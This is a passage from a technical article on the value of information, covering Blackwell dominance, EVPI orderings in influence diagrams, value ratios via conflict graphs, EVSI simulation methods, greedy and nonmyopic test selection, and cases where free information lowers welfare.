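| Weak | 34.0% | 25.5% | 0 | 0 |

When the drug is mild, the good test is better, because missing a sick patient is worse than treating a healthy one. A harsh drug reverses this, so the specific test is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about medical classification: without a Blackwell ranking, the better source can depend on the threshold at which doctors intervene.

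The example also shows why the converse in Blackwell's theorem is true. Any rule for using a test can be described by two numbers, the share of sick patients it treats and the share of healthy ones. Treating only patients who test positive on the specific test gives 60% and 5%. With the good test, a doctor who treats 60% of the sick has to treat at least 13% of the healthy. The pairs she can reach with the good test form a convex set, because she can randomise between rules, and (60%, 5%) lies outside it, so a straight line separates the pair from the set. If the payoffs weight treating more sick patients against treating fewer healthy ones according to the slope of that line, the specific test is strictly better. The general proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the same argument with more states and actions.

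Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a shortcut for comparing tests with two results when there are two states. One test is at least as good as another exactly when the chance of disease is at least as high after its positive result and at least as low after its negative result. The good test's range, from 5.1% to 65.9%, contains the weak test's range but only overlaps with the specific test's. Börgers (2023) points out in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* that the ranking doesn't depend on the prior, so these comparisons hold whatever share of patients is sick.

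### How often a ranking exists

Blackwell's paper includes an application in which one of four sampling options is clearly best. Suppose 10% of people carry a gene and 30% have a disease. Either the two are unrelated and 3% of people have both, or they are linked and 6% have both. A researcher can draw people at random from one of four groups (people with the gene, without the gene, with the disease, or without the disease) and check them for the other characteristic.

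| Draw from | Check for | Chance of finding it if unrelated | Chance of finding it if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | Disease | 30% | 60% |
| The sick | Gene | 10% | 20% |
| The healthy | Gene | 10% | 5.7% |
| Non-carriers | Disease | 30% | 26.7% |

For any decision whose payoff depends only on whether the gene and the disease are linked, carriers are the best group to sample. In general, the rarest of the four groups is the best one to sample. A sample of 50 carriers is also better than any other mix of 50 people from these groups. Non-carriers are the worst choice, and the other two groups can't be ranked against each other.

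With more than two states, rankings are much rarer. Suppose a test is never positive for healthy patients, positive half the time for mild cases and always positive for severe ones. Blackwell shows that it outranks another two-result test only if the other test's positive rate for mild cases is midway between its rates for healthy patients and severe cases. It therefore does not outrank a nearly useless test whose positive rates for healthy, mild and severe cases are 50%, 50% and 51%.

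De Lara and Gossner explain that the ranking is so incomplete because it requires all decision-makers to agree. Some researchers rank more pairs of observations by considering only problems in which a higher result always calls for a higher action.

Checking every decision problem is impossible, but with two states it is enough to check choices between two actions, with one such choice for each probability at which the better action switches. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses V-shaped payoff functions of this kind to rank the signals available to people and AI systems that make decisions together.

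A higher-ranked source may be no more useful than a lower-ranked one in a particular problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example with two equally likely states and a test that is right 75% of the time. Two independent readings outrank one, because ignoring the second reading garbles the pair. But someone who only has to guess the state is right 75% of the time with one reading or two, because when the readings disagree, they cancel out and the two states are again equally likely.

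### One source instead of another, or both

Blackwell's ranking compares sources as alternatives, so it doesn't show what one would add to the other. If the doctor runs the good test twice, each run counts as a garbled copy of the other, with an $M$ that leaves every result unchanged. But the second run adds 0.08 to the value of the first if their errors are independent, while a second printout of the same result would add nothing.

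The difference is in how the two sources relate to each other, which the matrices $P$ and $Q$ do not determine. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) states that one source is a garbled copy of another if and only if some joint distribution of the two makes the first independent of the state given the second. The actual joint distribution may not have this property, and for the two runs it does not.

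A third source can reverse a ranking, making the typed report, a garbled copy, worth more than the original result. Suppose a colleague who knows whether the patient is sick reads the report and tells the doctor only whether it is right. With the report and this comment, the doctor knows whether the patient is sick, and the two are worth 14. With the original result and the comment, she can't be sure what the report said, and the two are worth only 12.1.

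Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, found the condition that prevents such reversals. One source is at least as good as another for all payoffs, whatever other sources are available, exactly when each of its results either reveals the state or determines what the other source shows. A machine's numerical reading meets this condition when compared with the positive or negative result calculated from it, but that result does not meet it when compared with the typed report, because typing errors are unpredictable.

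### Ordering variables by their position in the graph

To use Blackwell's theorem, an analyst needs the probabilities of each result. Sometimes the graph alone guarantees that one variable is a garbled copy of another. Poh and Horvitz, whose paper dates from 1996, used this to order variables by their value of perfect information. Let $X$ and $Y$ be chance nodes that are not descendants of the decision, and let $V$ be the only utility node. Then

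$$Y\perp V\mid X\quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{EVPI}(X)\ge\mathrm{EVPI}(Y).$$

This is because $Y$ is informative about the payoff only through $X$. Someone who knows $X$ could generate a substitute for $Y$ by drawing from the probabilities $P(y\mid x)$, which serve as the matrix $M$.

The doctor's graph contains the chain Disease → Result → Report, with Disease also affecting Health. Suppose the doctor sees none of these variables yet. Disease d-separates Result from Health, and Result d-separates Report from Health, so in every model with this graph

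$$\mathrm{EVPI}(\text{Disease})\ge\mathrm{EVPI}(\text{Result})\ge\mathrm{EVPI}(\text{Report}).$$

Perfect information about Result means seeing what the test shows, errors included. The three values are 14, 8.8 and 7.4 with the good test, and 14, 0 and 0 with the weak one. The order is the same, but the graph doesn't show how large the gaps are.

Along a chain like this, observing a variable closer to the payoff is worth at least as much as observing one further away. When variables don't lie on a single chain, distance is a poor guide to their value. If the temperature of the ward also affected Health, it would be one arrow from the payoff and Result would be two arrows away, but neither would d-separate the other from Health. The temperature might matter a great deal or hardly at all, so we can't rank the two from the graph alone.

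The rule also misses some orderings that the ordinary graph test can find. For example, Calibration is worthless on its own, so Result must be worth at least as much, even though Result does not d-separate Calibration from Health.

To find the orderings, Poh and Horvitz draw a second graph with only the chance nodes. They check pairs of nodes that are neighbours in the original diagram, or that have only a decision between them. If $X$ d-separates $Y$ from the payoff, observing $X$ is worth at least as much as observing $Y$, and they draw an arrow from $Y$ to $X$. Further orderings follow by transitivity. In their example with seven chance nodes, this ranks six of the 21 pairs.

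Even a partial order can spare an analyst some calculations. If $X$ is worth at least as much as $Y$ and costs less to observe, $X$ has the higher net value, so an analyst looking for the best observation can drop $Y$ without calculating anything. Once the analyst has calculated that Result is worth 8.8, no variable that Result d-separates from Health can be worth more. The theorem also holds for sets of variables. An analyst still building a model can use the theorem to decide which variables to refine first.

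### The largest possible gain

Ranking observations doesn't show how much each could be worth. When payoffs are unknown, the gain in expected utility has no upper limit, because doubling every payoff doubles the gain. A ratio of expected payoffs avoids this problem.

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, use such a ratio to measure the value of memory. They divide a player's best expected payoff if it remembered everything it once knew by its best expected payoff with its original, imperfect memory. In one of their games, these payoffs are 3/2 and 2/3, so the value of recall is 9/4. A player who also learned the outcome of a chance event could expect 2, but that would be new information, not memory. In games with several players, better recall can do harm.

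That measure requires known payoffs. In October 2026 Berker and colleagues removed this requirement by looking for the payoffs that make the ratio as large as possible. They start from a decision tree with known probabilities, in which the decision-maker can't tell some of the decision points apart. Added information lets it distinguish more of them. If $v$ assigns a payoff to every complete outcome, and $V(v)$ is the best attainable expected payoff, the value ratio is

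$$\mathrm{VR}=\sup_{v\ge 0,\;v\ne 0}\frac{V_{\text{with}}(v)}{V_{\text{without}}(v)}.$$

A small ratio guarantees that the information can't help much, whatever the objective. This is useful, for example, to someone who has to set a privacy rule before knowing the decision-maker's objective.

Their simplest example is a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Suppose buying a good car or declining a lemon pays 1, and the other two outcomes pay 0. A buyer who has the car inspected knows which it is and always earns 1, while an uninformed buyer earns 0.5 on average, so the ratio is 2. No other non-negative payoffs can raise the ratio above 2. An uninformed buyer who flips a coin takes the same action as the informed one half the time, whatever the state of the car, and so earns at least half as much on average.

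### Conflict graphs

The general method builds a conflict graph for each policy the informed decision-maker could follow. The graph's vertices are the outcomes the policy can reach. An edge connects two outcomes if no deterministic policy of the uninformed decision-maker could reach both, because they require different actions at points it can't tell apart. For the used car, the graph has two vertices, "good car, buy" and "lemon, decline", joined by an edge.

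A set of vertices with no edges among them is called independent. The uninformed decision-maker can aim for all the outcomes in such a set with a single policy. The fractional chromatic number of a graph, written $\chi_f$, is the smallest $k$ for which we can draw an independent set at random so that every vertex has a chance of at least $1/k$ of being in it. By drawing a policy this way, the uninformed decision-maker earns at least $1/k$ of what the informed one does. Berker and colleagues prove that for some payoffs it can't do better, which gives

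$$\mathrm{VR}=\max_{\hat\pi}\chi_f(G_{\hat\pi}),$$

where $\hat\pi$ runs over the deterministic policies of the informed decision-maker and $G_{\hat\pi}$ is the conflict graph of each. As with their other results, this assumes that the decision-maker never faces the same decision twice without knowing it.

The name comes from colouring problems, in which neighbouring vertices must have different colours. A ring of five vertices, or five-cycle, needs three colours. In the fractional version, each vertex can have two of five colours and share none with its neighbours, which gives a ratio of 5/2.

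A forgetful traveller's problem has this conflict graph. The traveller reads the name of a destination, chosen at random from five arranged in a ring, and then forgets it. Each route passes two forks, and each fork is on the routes to two neighbouring destinations, one requiring a left turn and the other a right. The traveller recognises each fork but remembers nothing else, and a wrong turn ends the trip.

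Suppose the five destinations are equally likely and arriving has a payoff of 1. A traveller who remembers the destination always arrives. One who forgets it has to decide in advance which way to turn at each fork, and no such plan works for two neighbouring destinations. A plan can therefore reach at most two of the five, so the forgetful traveller's best expected payoff is 2/5, and the ratio of the remembering traveller's payoff to this is 5/2.

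### Whole numbers and hard problems

For a decision-maker with perfect recall, the value ratio of perfect information is always a whole number. This is because perfect recall makes every conflict graph a cograph, a type of graph whose $\chi_f$ equals the size of the largest group of vertices that all have edges to one another. For instance, a doctor who chooses once among six treatments has a ratio of 6 if there are at least six possible diseases. The value ratio of recall can be a fraction, as in the forgetful traveller example.

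Berker and colleagues also show that deciding whether the ratio for perfect information reaches a given number is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, and NP-complete questions are the hardest in that class. Here the proof is a policy for the informed decision-maker. Unless every question in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can guarantee to find more than about 63% of the true ratio. But if each group of indistinguishable points is small, a computer can find the exact ratio quickly.

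The same question about recall is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is among the hardest questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Here the choice is a set of payoffs and a policy for the player who remembers, and the replies are the forgetful player's policies. Even checking a proposed choice is hard, because there can be so many replies. Most computer scientists believe such questions are harder than those in NP. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro found the construction behind the NP-completeness proof and helped find the proof for recall.

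### A tighter bound for noisy tests

The value ratio allows the payoff to depend on everything that happens in the tree, including the test result. So even a test that comes out positive at random has a ratio of 2, because one possible payoff rewards the doctor for treating exactly the patients who test positive. The doctor's influence diagram has no arrow from Result to Health, which rules out this payoff.

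If the payoff depends only on the state $x$ and the action $a$, a short calculation gives a tighter bound. Let $V_0$ be the best expected payoff without the test. For any result $y$ and any action,

$$\sum_x P(x)P(y\mid x)\,u(a,x)\;\le\;\max_x P(y\mid x)\sum_x P(x)\,u(a,x)\;\le\;\max_x P(y\mid x)\,V_0.$$

The left side is the doctor's expected payoff from taking action $a$ after result $y$, weighted by the probability of $y$. Summing over results shows that the test can multiply the expected payoff by at most $\sum_y\max_x P(y\mid x)$. If a positive result is at least as likely for the sick as for the healthy, this bound is the sensitivity plus the specificity.

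The limit is therefore 1.7 for the good test, 1.55 for the specific one and 1.1 for the weak one. It is 2 for a test that is always right and 1 for one that is positive at random. These limits hold for any treatments with non-negative payoffs and any share of sick patients. The good test reaches its limit if 30% of patients are sick and the payoff is 1/0.3 for treating a sick patient, 1/0.7 for leaving a healthy one untreated, and 0 for everything else. With the doctor's original payoffs, the good test raises expected utility from 80 to 88.8, a ratio of only 1.11.

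## Computing the value of information and choosing a set of observations

An analyst who knows every probability and payoff can calculate exactly what an observation is worth by solving the influence diagram once with the information link and once without it. This can take a long time in a large diagram, and finding the best set of observations can be much harder than valuing one.

### Reusing work between two solutions

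The second solution can usually reuse work from the first. Suppose a detailed model includes dozens of complications and side effects of the disease and the treatment. Solving it once gives four numbers, the expected utility for each combination of disease and treatment. To value a new test for the disease, the analyst needs only these four numbers, together with the frequency of the disease and the test's error rates.

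Shachter's 1999 algorithm does this systematically with a rooted cluster tree. A cluster is a set of variables that the computer handles in one table. Each chance node shares a cluster with its parents, and a variable that appears in two clusters also appears in every cluster between them. The computer starts at the outermost clusters and works towards the root. At each cluster, it sums over the chance nodes and maximises over the decisions that the next cluster doesn't contain, then passes on the smaller table. Early decisions lie nearer the root than later ones, so the algorithm works backwards in time.

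To value an observation of $B$ before a decision $D$, the analyst fixes $B$ at one of its values and repeats the calculation only in the clusters between $B$ and the root, because the tables from the other clusters are still correct. The analyst does this for every value of $B$ and adds the results right after the computer chooses the best action at $D$, which gives the expected utility with the link from $B$ to $D$. To value an observation that the decision-maker already has, the analyst delays it, so that the computer sums over the hidden variable before maximising over actions.

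If $B$ appears neither in a cluster with $D$ nor further out along $D$'s branch, observing it before $D$ has no value, and no calculation is needed. Dittmer and Jensen's 1997 method also used one tree for many valuations, but it added $B$ to more clusters and so needed larger tables. Shachter's version does the same amount of computation without storing the larger tables.

*Value of Information in Decision Systems* (Xu, 2003) extends the idea to problems that repeat over time, such as following up patients treated for colorectal cancer. The diagram for each period has the same structure, so Xu builds a small tree for a short stretch of time and reuses it for the rest.

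### Pruning the diagram first

Deleting nonrequisite links makes both solutions smaller. With ten yes-or-no observations, a deterministic policy for a yes-or-no decision must cover $2^{10}=1{,}024$ cases, so there are $2^{1024}$ such policies. If the graph test leaves three observations, there are eight cases and $2^8=256$ policies.

If an agent remembers enough, the computer can find the best action for each case separately instead of listing policies. Pruning then saves a factor of 128. It can save much more if the agent forgets, because the computer may have to choose the agent's rules for different decisions together.

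However, pruning is safe only if the goal is to maximise expected utility without further constraints. Terho and colleagues warn that a nonrequisite observation can matter to someone who wants to limit the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose an investor chooses between a sure $4,000 and an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. The investor's other income is equally likely to be $10,000 or nothing, and the choice doesn't affect it. An investor who maximises expected money takes the gamble either way, so observing the other income is worth nothing to them.

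Now suppose the investor must never end up with less than $4,000 in total. If they don't know the other income, they have to take the sure sum, and their total averages $9,000. If they know it, they can gamble whenever the other income is $10,000, which raises the average to $9,500. The observation is worth $500, although the graph test would have deleted it.

### Influence diagrams as integer programs

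Many recent methods translate the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Such a program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For each set of observations and each action, a variable equals 1 if the action is taken and 0 otherwise, and the constraints allow exactly one action per set.

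An earlier translation, Decision Programming, also has a variable for every complete outcome of the diagram. Terho and colleagues' 2026 formulation groups outcomes that look the same to the decision-maker. In the doctor's problem with the good test, there are eight combinations of disease, result and treatment, but only four of result and treatment. The program needs one number for each of these four, which is the utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

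| Result | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32.8 | 14 |
| Negative | 47.2 | 56 |

Choosing the larger number in each row gives 32.8 + 56 = 88.8, the expected utility with the test. The grouping helps far more when a diagram has many unobserved variables. In a turbine maintenance problem with six possible values for each uncertain quantity, it cut the number of variables in the program from about 90 million to about 70,000.

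Terho and colleagues compared their formulation with Decision Programming and with a translation based on rooted junction trees, which are similar to Shachter's cluster trees. They generated 50 random versions of each problem and allowed one hour per version. The table gives the average time in seconds for the versions that each method solved.

| Problem | New formulation | Junction trees | Decision Programming |
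|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 values per uncertain quantity | 2.6 | 42 | None solved |
| Turbine, 4 values | 49 | 758 (10 of 50 solved) | None solved |
| Oil wildcatter, 6 optional tests | 10 | 804 | 1,878 |
| Oil wildcatter, 7 optional tests | 107 | None solved | None solved |
| Lake restoration, 9 values | 1.1 | 3,080 (37 of 50 solved) | None solved |

The goal in the lake problem was to maximise the average payoff in the worst 20% of cases, so the speed-up isn't limited to maximising expected utility. The new program still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables, and it ran out of memory with eight oil tests. Junction trees remain better for some problems, including a version of the oil problem where the wildcatter sees each result before choosing the next test.

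These programs can also find the best policy for an agent that forgets, but no known method does this quickly in general. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 test problems. A leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones, so they looked instead for strategies that the agent cannot improve by a small change at any single decision point. Their best methods were forms of regret matching, an algorithm from research on games. At each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and picks actions in proportion to the positive totals. Regret matching was usually many times faster than gradient descent, and the strategies it found were at least as good.

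Such a strategy may still be far from the best one, so using it to value information is risky. In the coin game for a forgetful agent, always choosing 0 is one such strategy. An analyst who mistook it for the best policy would wrongly conclude that remembering the first decision is worth nothing.

### Data that nobody has collected yet

A clinical trial with hundreds of patients has too many possible results to list, so analysts usually estimate its value by simulation. The standard method uses two nested loops. The outer loop simulates possible data sets. For each data set, the inner loop draws many values of the unknown quantities from their distribution given those data and averages the utility of each treatment. With 1,000 data sets and 10,000 draws for each, the analyst has to run the health model 10 million times. According to *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample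 information* (Strong, Brennan and Oakley, 2013), few such analyses had been published because they required so much computation.

Nested simulation also gains accuracy slowly. In ordinary simulation, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as much work. In nested simulation, the inner averages are noisy, and choosing the treatment with the highest average favours treatments whose averages are too high by chance. The analyst therefore has to increase the number of inner draws as well as the number of data sets. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) analyses a problem with the same nested form. If the two numbers grow in proportion, making the error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much work, and no other way of dividing the work between them is as efficient as ordinary simulation.

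Regression avoids the inner loop:

1. Draw values for all the unknown quantities from their prior distribution, and run the model once to find the utility of each action.
2. Simulate the data that the study would produce if those values were true.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. Then, for each action $a$, fit a regression $\hat g_a$ that predicts its utility from a summary $y$ of the data.
4. For each simulated data set, take the highest predicted utility. Average these, and subtract the best average utility of a single action.

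With $K$ simulated data sets $y_1,\dots,y_K$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{EVSI}\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\max_a\hat g_a(y_k)\;-\;\max_a\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\hat g_a(y_k).$$

This works because a regression estimates the average of one variable given another, which is what the inner loop calculates. For the doctor's good test, the analyst would simulate patients and their test results, then average the utility of no treatment separately for positive and negative results. With enough patients, the averages approach 34.1 and 94.9, the figures that Bayes' rule gives.

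In one published comparison, which *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (2016) reproduces, the standard method used 10 billion simulations and the regression used one million. The paper proposes another shortcut, moment matching, which suits a choice between two options. The value of a study depends on how far its data could move the expected difference between the options. Before the study, this expectation has the same mean as the simulated differences, but its variance is smaller by the average variance that would remain after the study. The analyst estimates the remaining variance with a few nested simulations, then shrinks the simulated differences towards their mean until they have this smaller variance.

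Moment matching was between 6 and 60 times faster than nested simulation in three examples in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021), but it is less reliable when a study is worth little. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) explains that the estimate then depends on a small difference between two variances, and therefore recommends the method only when the unknown quantities are worth learning about.

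The fastest estimator depends on the problem. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) compared nested simulation with four alternatives in three case studies. Moment matching was fastest in the two studies whose health models ran quickly, where fitting an accurate regression took relatively long. In the third, the health model ran too slowly for nested simulation to be feasible.

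Other researchers have reduced the computation that the nested method needs. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) combines rough estimates that use few inner draws with corrections that use progressively more. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, tested ways of choosing the simulated measurements so that fewer are needed, on problems including metal fatigue and slope stability. The best way again varied strongly between problems. Regression is still used, and *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) adapts it to studies that lose some of their data, because an analyst who assumed complete data would be valuing a different study from the one that will be run.

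### Why values don't add up

Valuing observations separately and buying the highest-valued ones within a budget can give a poor set, because observations can be worth less or more together than the sum of their separate values. A second run of the good test adds only 0.08 to the value of the first, while two fair bits are worth 0 separately and 0.5 together to an agent that earns 1 for correctly guessing their exclusive-or.

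A greedy search adds one observation at a time and stops when no single observation is worth its cost. Suppose two bits are worth nothing separately but 0.5 together, and observing each costs 0.1. The greedy search observes neither, because either one alone would lose 0.1, even though observing both would gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Checking every set of observations would find the pair, but 20 possible observations form more than a million sets.

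The best choice of observations also depends on whether the decision maker can see one result before choosing the next observation. Suppose each run of the good test lowers the patient's utility by 0.1. One run has a net value of 8.70, and committing to two runs has a net value of 8.68. The best plan is to repeat the test only after a positive result. It leads to the same treatments as running the test twice, but only 41% of patients need the second run, so its net value is 8.74. A plan in which the next observation depends on earlier results is called a conditional plan.

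### Looking more than one test ahead

Diagnostic programs in the 1970s and 1980s usually chose tests greedily. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a 1991 paper with a later online date, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out that a greedy program values each test on the assumption that the doctor will act immediately afterwards, then contradicts that assumption by evaluating another test. As a result, the program can stop even when a group of tests would together be worth their total cost.

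Their alternative starts in the same way, by calculating the net value of each test on its own. If any is positive, the doctor runs the best test. Otherwise:

1. Rank the tests by net value.
2. Calculate the net value of the top two tests together, then of the top three, and so on.
3. If any of these groups has a positive net value, run the top test.
4. Update the probabilities with its result and start again.

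With 20 tests, this means valuing at most 20 groups instead of a million. But a group of 20 yes-or-no tests still has over a million possible combinations of results, so Heckerman and colleagues approximate its value too. They assume two possible diagnoses, two actions, and tests whose results are independent given the diagnosis. Each result then contributes a weight of evidence,

$$w=\ln\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{sick})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{healthy})},$$

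and the doctor treats the patient if the weights add up to more than a threshold. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent weights is approximately normal. The analyst needs only its mean and variance for sick patients and for healthy ones to estimate how often each group would get the drug.

Suppose, for example, that the doctor can run the weak test many times, with independent errors, at a cost of 0.1 per run. Each positive result has a weight of $\ln(0.6/0.5)=0.18$ and each negative result has a weight of $\ln(0.4/0.5)=-0.22$. The doctor should withhold the drug only if the total weight is below −0.54, which one or two results cannot reach.

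| Runs of the weak test | Exact value | Normal approximation | Exact value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 2.73 | 0.71 |

A doctor who chooses tests greedily would never run this one, because the first run is worth nothing. The new method shows that 20 runs are worth their cost, and the approximation is already close for three runs.

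The method can still miss a good combination. Each group includes all the tests ranked above its last member, so a worthwhile pair near the bottom of the list may appear only in groups with expensive tests that add nothing. Greedy selection may work better in practice than these examples suggest. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which greedy selection did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

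### Exact selection along a chain

For some graphs, a computer can find the best set of observations without checking every possible set. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows how to do this for chains, where each variable depends on the rest only through its immediate neighbours. Its main example is a battery-powered sensor that can take only a few readings of the temperature in a building, and the aim is to choose the most useful hours of the day to take them.

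Suppose the building's controller makes a separate decision each hour, with a payoff that depends on that hour's temperature. Readings at 9:00 and 15:00 split the day into independent stretches, so given both readings, measurements before 9:00 or after 15:00 don't improve the estimate of the noon temperature. The computer can therefore solve short stretches first and combine the results.

Let $L_{a:b}(k)$ be the best total payoff for the hours strictly between $a$ and $b$, when the controller knows the temperatures at $a$ and $b$ and can buy $k$ more readings. Let $R_j$ be the expected payoff for hour $j$ when the controller knows its temperature. If readings have no cost beyond using up the budget,

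$$L_{a:b}(k)=\max\Big\{L_{a:b}(0),\;\max_{a<j<b}\big[R_j+L_{a:j}(0)+L_{j:b}(k-1)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $j$ is the earliest new reading, so the controller takes none between $a$ and $j$ and uses the rest of the budget on the hours after $j$. For $n$ variables and a budget of $B$ readings, the algorithm evaluates about $Bn^3/6$ expected payoffs. Choosing 12 of 24 hours takes roughly 28,000 evaluations, although there are 2.7 million possible choices. A similar algorithm finds the best conditional plan, but it takes more computation because the next reading and the split of the remaining budget between the stretches can depend on the temperatures read so far.

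Krause and Guestrin tested the algorithms on real data, using measures of uncertainty in place of payoffs. With temperatures from a research laboratory, the algorithms reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than greedy selection or evenly spaced readings when the budget covered fewer than about half the hours. With larger budgets, the greedy set was almost identical to the best one. The advantage was bigger in a genetics problem, where the algorithm chooses which positions in a stretch of DNA an expert should label. After six labels, classification error was 25% lower than with greedy selection.

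### Why slightly richer graphs are hard

The next simplest graph has one hidden cause and several effects that are independent given the cause, such as one disease and several tests. For any one combination of results, a computer can quickly find the probability of disease. But valuing the whole set of tests means considering every combination, and Krause and Guestrin prove that there is no general shortcut. The problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

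Their proof turns such a formula into a decision problem. They choose the probabilities so that all the tests can be positive only if a hidden, random assignment of truth values to the variables satisfies the formula. The payoffs make acting worthwhile only when every test is positive, and are scaled so that the value of the tests equals the number of satisfying assignments. Even a rough estimate would be hard to guarantee, because an estimate always within a fixed factor of the true value would be zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so computing it would solve an NP-complete problem.

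This rules out a guarantee on relative error, but absolute error is much easier to control. If utilities lie between 0 and 100, about 18,000 simulated sets of test results are enough to estimate the expected utility with the tests to within 1 point, with 95% confidence. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality and does not depend on the number of tests.

Choosing the best set of observations is harder than computing the value of a given set. Krause and Guestrin prove that the choice is NP^PP-complete even for polytrees, which are graphs with no loops when the arrows' directions are ignored. Roughly, a computer would have to search through the possible sets and solve a counting problem for each. The same is true for two chains that depend on each other, such as the temperatures in adjoining rooms, because a reading in one room no longer makes the later temperatures independent of the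 earlier ones.

For several sensors, Krause and Guestrin use a heuristic that finds the best schedule for one sensor while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, and repeats until the improvements become small. In a trial with three sensors that controlled a building's lights, one reading per sensor per day did nearly as well as ten. They estimate that scheduling could make the sensor network last three times as long with little loss.

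### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection comes with a guarantee if extra observations have diminishing returns. Let $f(A)$ be the value of a set of observations $A$. The function $f$ is submodular if adding an observation $x$ to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B)\quad\text{whenever }A\subseteq B\text{ and }x\notin B.$$

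For example, suppose each smoke detector covers certain rooms, and $f$ is the number of rooms covered. A new detector may cover rooms that others already cover, so it tends to add fewer rooms as more detectors are installed.

If $f$ is submodular, never falls when we add an observation, and is zero for the empty set, a greedy choice of $k$ observations achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value that $k$ observations can give. To see why, call the best value $V^*$ and suppose the greedy set has reached a value of $g$. Adding all $k$ members of the best set would close the gap $V^*-g$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close a $1/k$ share of the gap when added alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps the remaining gap is at most

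$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^kV^*\;\le\;\frac{V^*}{e}.$$

Decision value never falls when we add a free observation, but it isn't generally submodular. Krause and Guestrin give an example with an object that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. Labelling it correctly earns 1, labelling it wrongly loses 3, and leaving it unlabelled earns 0. Two independent readings of the class are each right 75% of the time. After one reading, the expected payoff from labelling is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so the reading is worth nothing. Two readings are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16, so labelling the object only when they agree earns 9/16 − 3/16 = 0.375 on average. The second reading adds more than the first because labelling has a positive expected payoff only when two readings agree.

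Without submodularity, greedy selection can obtain very little of the available value. For example, suppose the agent that earns 1 for guessing the exclusive-or of two bits can also observe a third bit, which helps only with a side bet and is worth 0.01. With a budget of two observations, a greedy search picks the third bit first. Either of the other bits then adds nothing, so the search ends with a value of 0.01, while observing the two exclusive-or bits would have given 0.5. Making the side bet smaller brings the ratio of these two values as close to zero as we like.

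In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) extend the guarantee from fixed sets to conditional plans. They require that the expected gain from an observation, given the results so far, never grow as more results come in. A plan that always takes the observation with the highest expected gain is then guaranteed to be competitive with the best plan. They apply this to problems such as active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label.

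Decision value usually fails this condition too. In the labelling example, the expected gain from the second reading rises from 0 to 0.375 after the first. But an analyst can sometimes replace decision value with an objective that meets the condition. If observations contain no errors, one such objective is the total probability of the possibilities they rule out. The two bits have four equally likely combinations. Observing one bit rules out half the probability and observing the other rules out another quarter, so an agent that chooses greedily by this objective has a reason to observe both. However, the guarantee then covers only the replacement objective. An agent that can observe only one bit rules out two-thirds of the probability that observing both would rule out, but its guess about the exclusive-or is no better than before.

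## When a decision-maker is better off not knowing

A decision-maker who turns down free information is not always making a mistake. Good's theorem, that free information cannot lower expected utility, has premises that sometimes fail. Skyrms and Ahmed and Salow spell them out, and they come to four:

- The decision-maker maximises expected utility, and doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the state of the world.
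- It learns exactly which one of several mutually exclusive answers is true, and updates on that answer by Bayes' rule.
- Looking changes nothing else. The state of the world, the available actions, their payoffs and other people's behaviour stay the same.
- The self that acts later has the same aims as the self that decides whether to look.

Information that seems free can still leave a decision-maker worse off. People at risk of an incurable inherited disease sometimes decline a free test because living with a bad result would be painful. The knowledge itself then lowers their utility, so the theorem doesn't apply. Waiting for information can also do harm. Skyrms imagines someone who can always get more free information and always postpone acting. If they look whenever looking is free, they never act.

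### When other people react

Suppose two farmers have square-root utility. One will harvest 100 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to get the 100. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 50, which has a utility of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. But if a forecaster announces who will get the 100 before they sign, that farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or 0, which has an expected utility of 5, so both would pay the forecaster not to make it.

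The effect of the forecast depends on who sees it and on who knows that they have seen it.

| Before the farmers sign | Anna's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the forecast | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Both see it | 5 | 5 |
| Anna sees it in secret | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Anna sees it, and Ben knows that she has | 5 | 5 |

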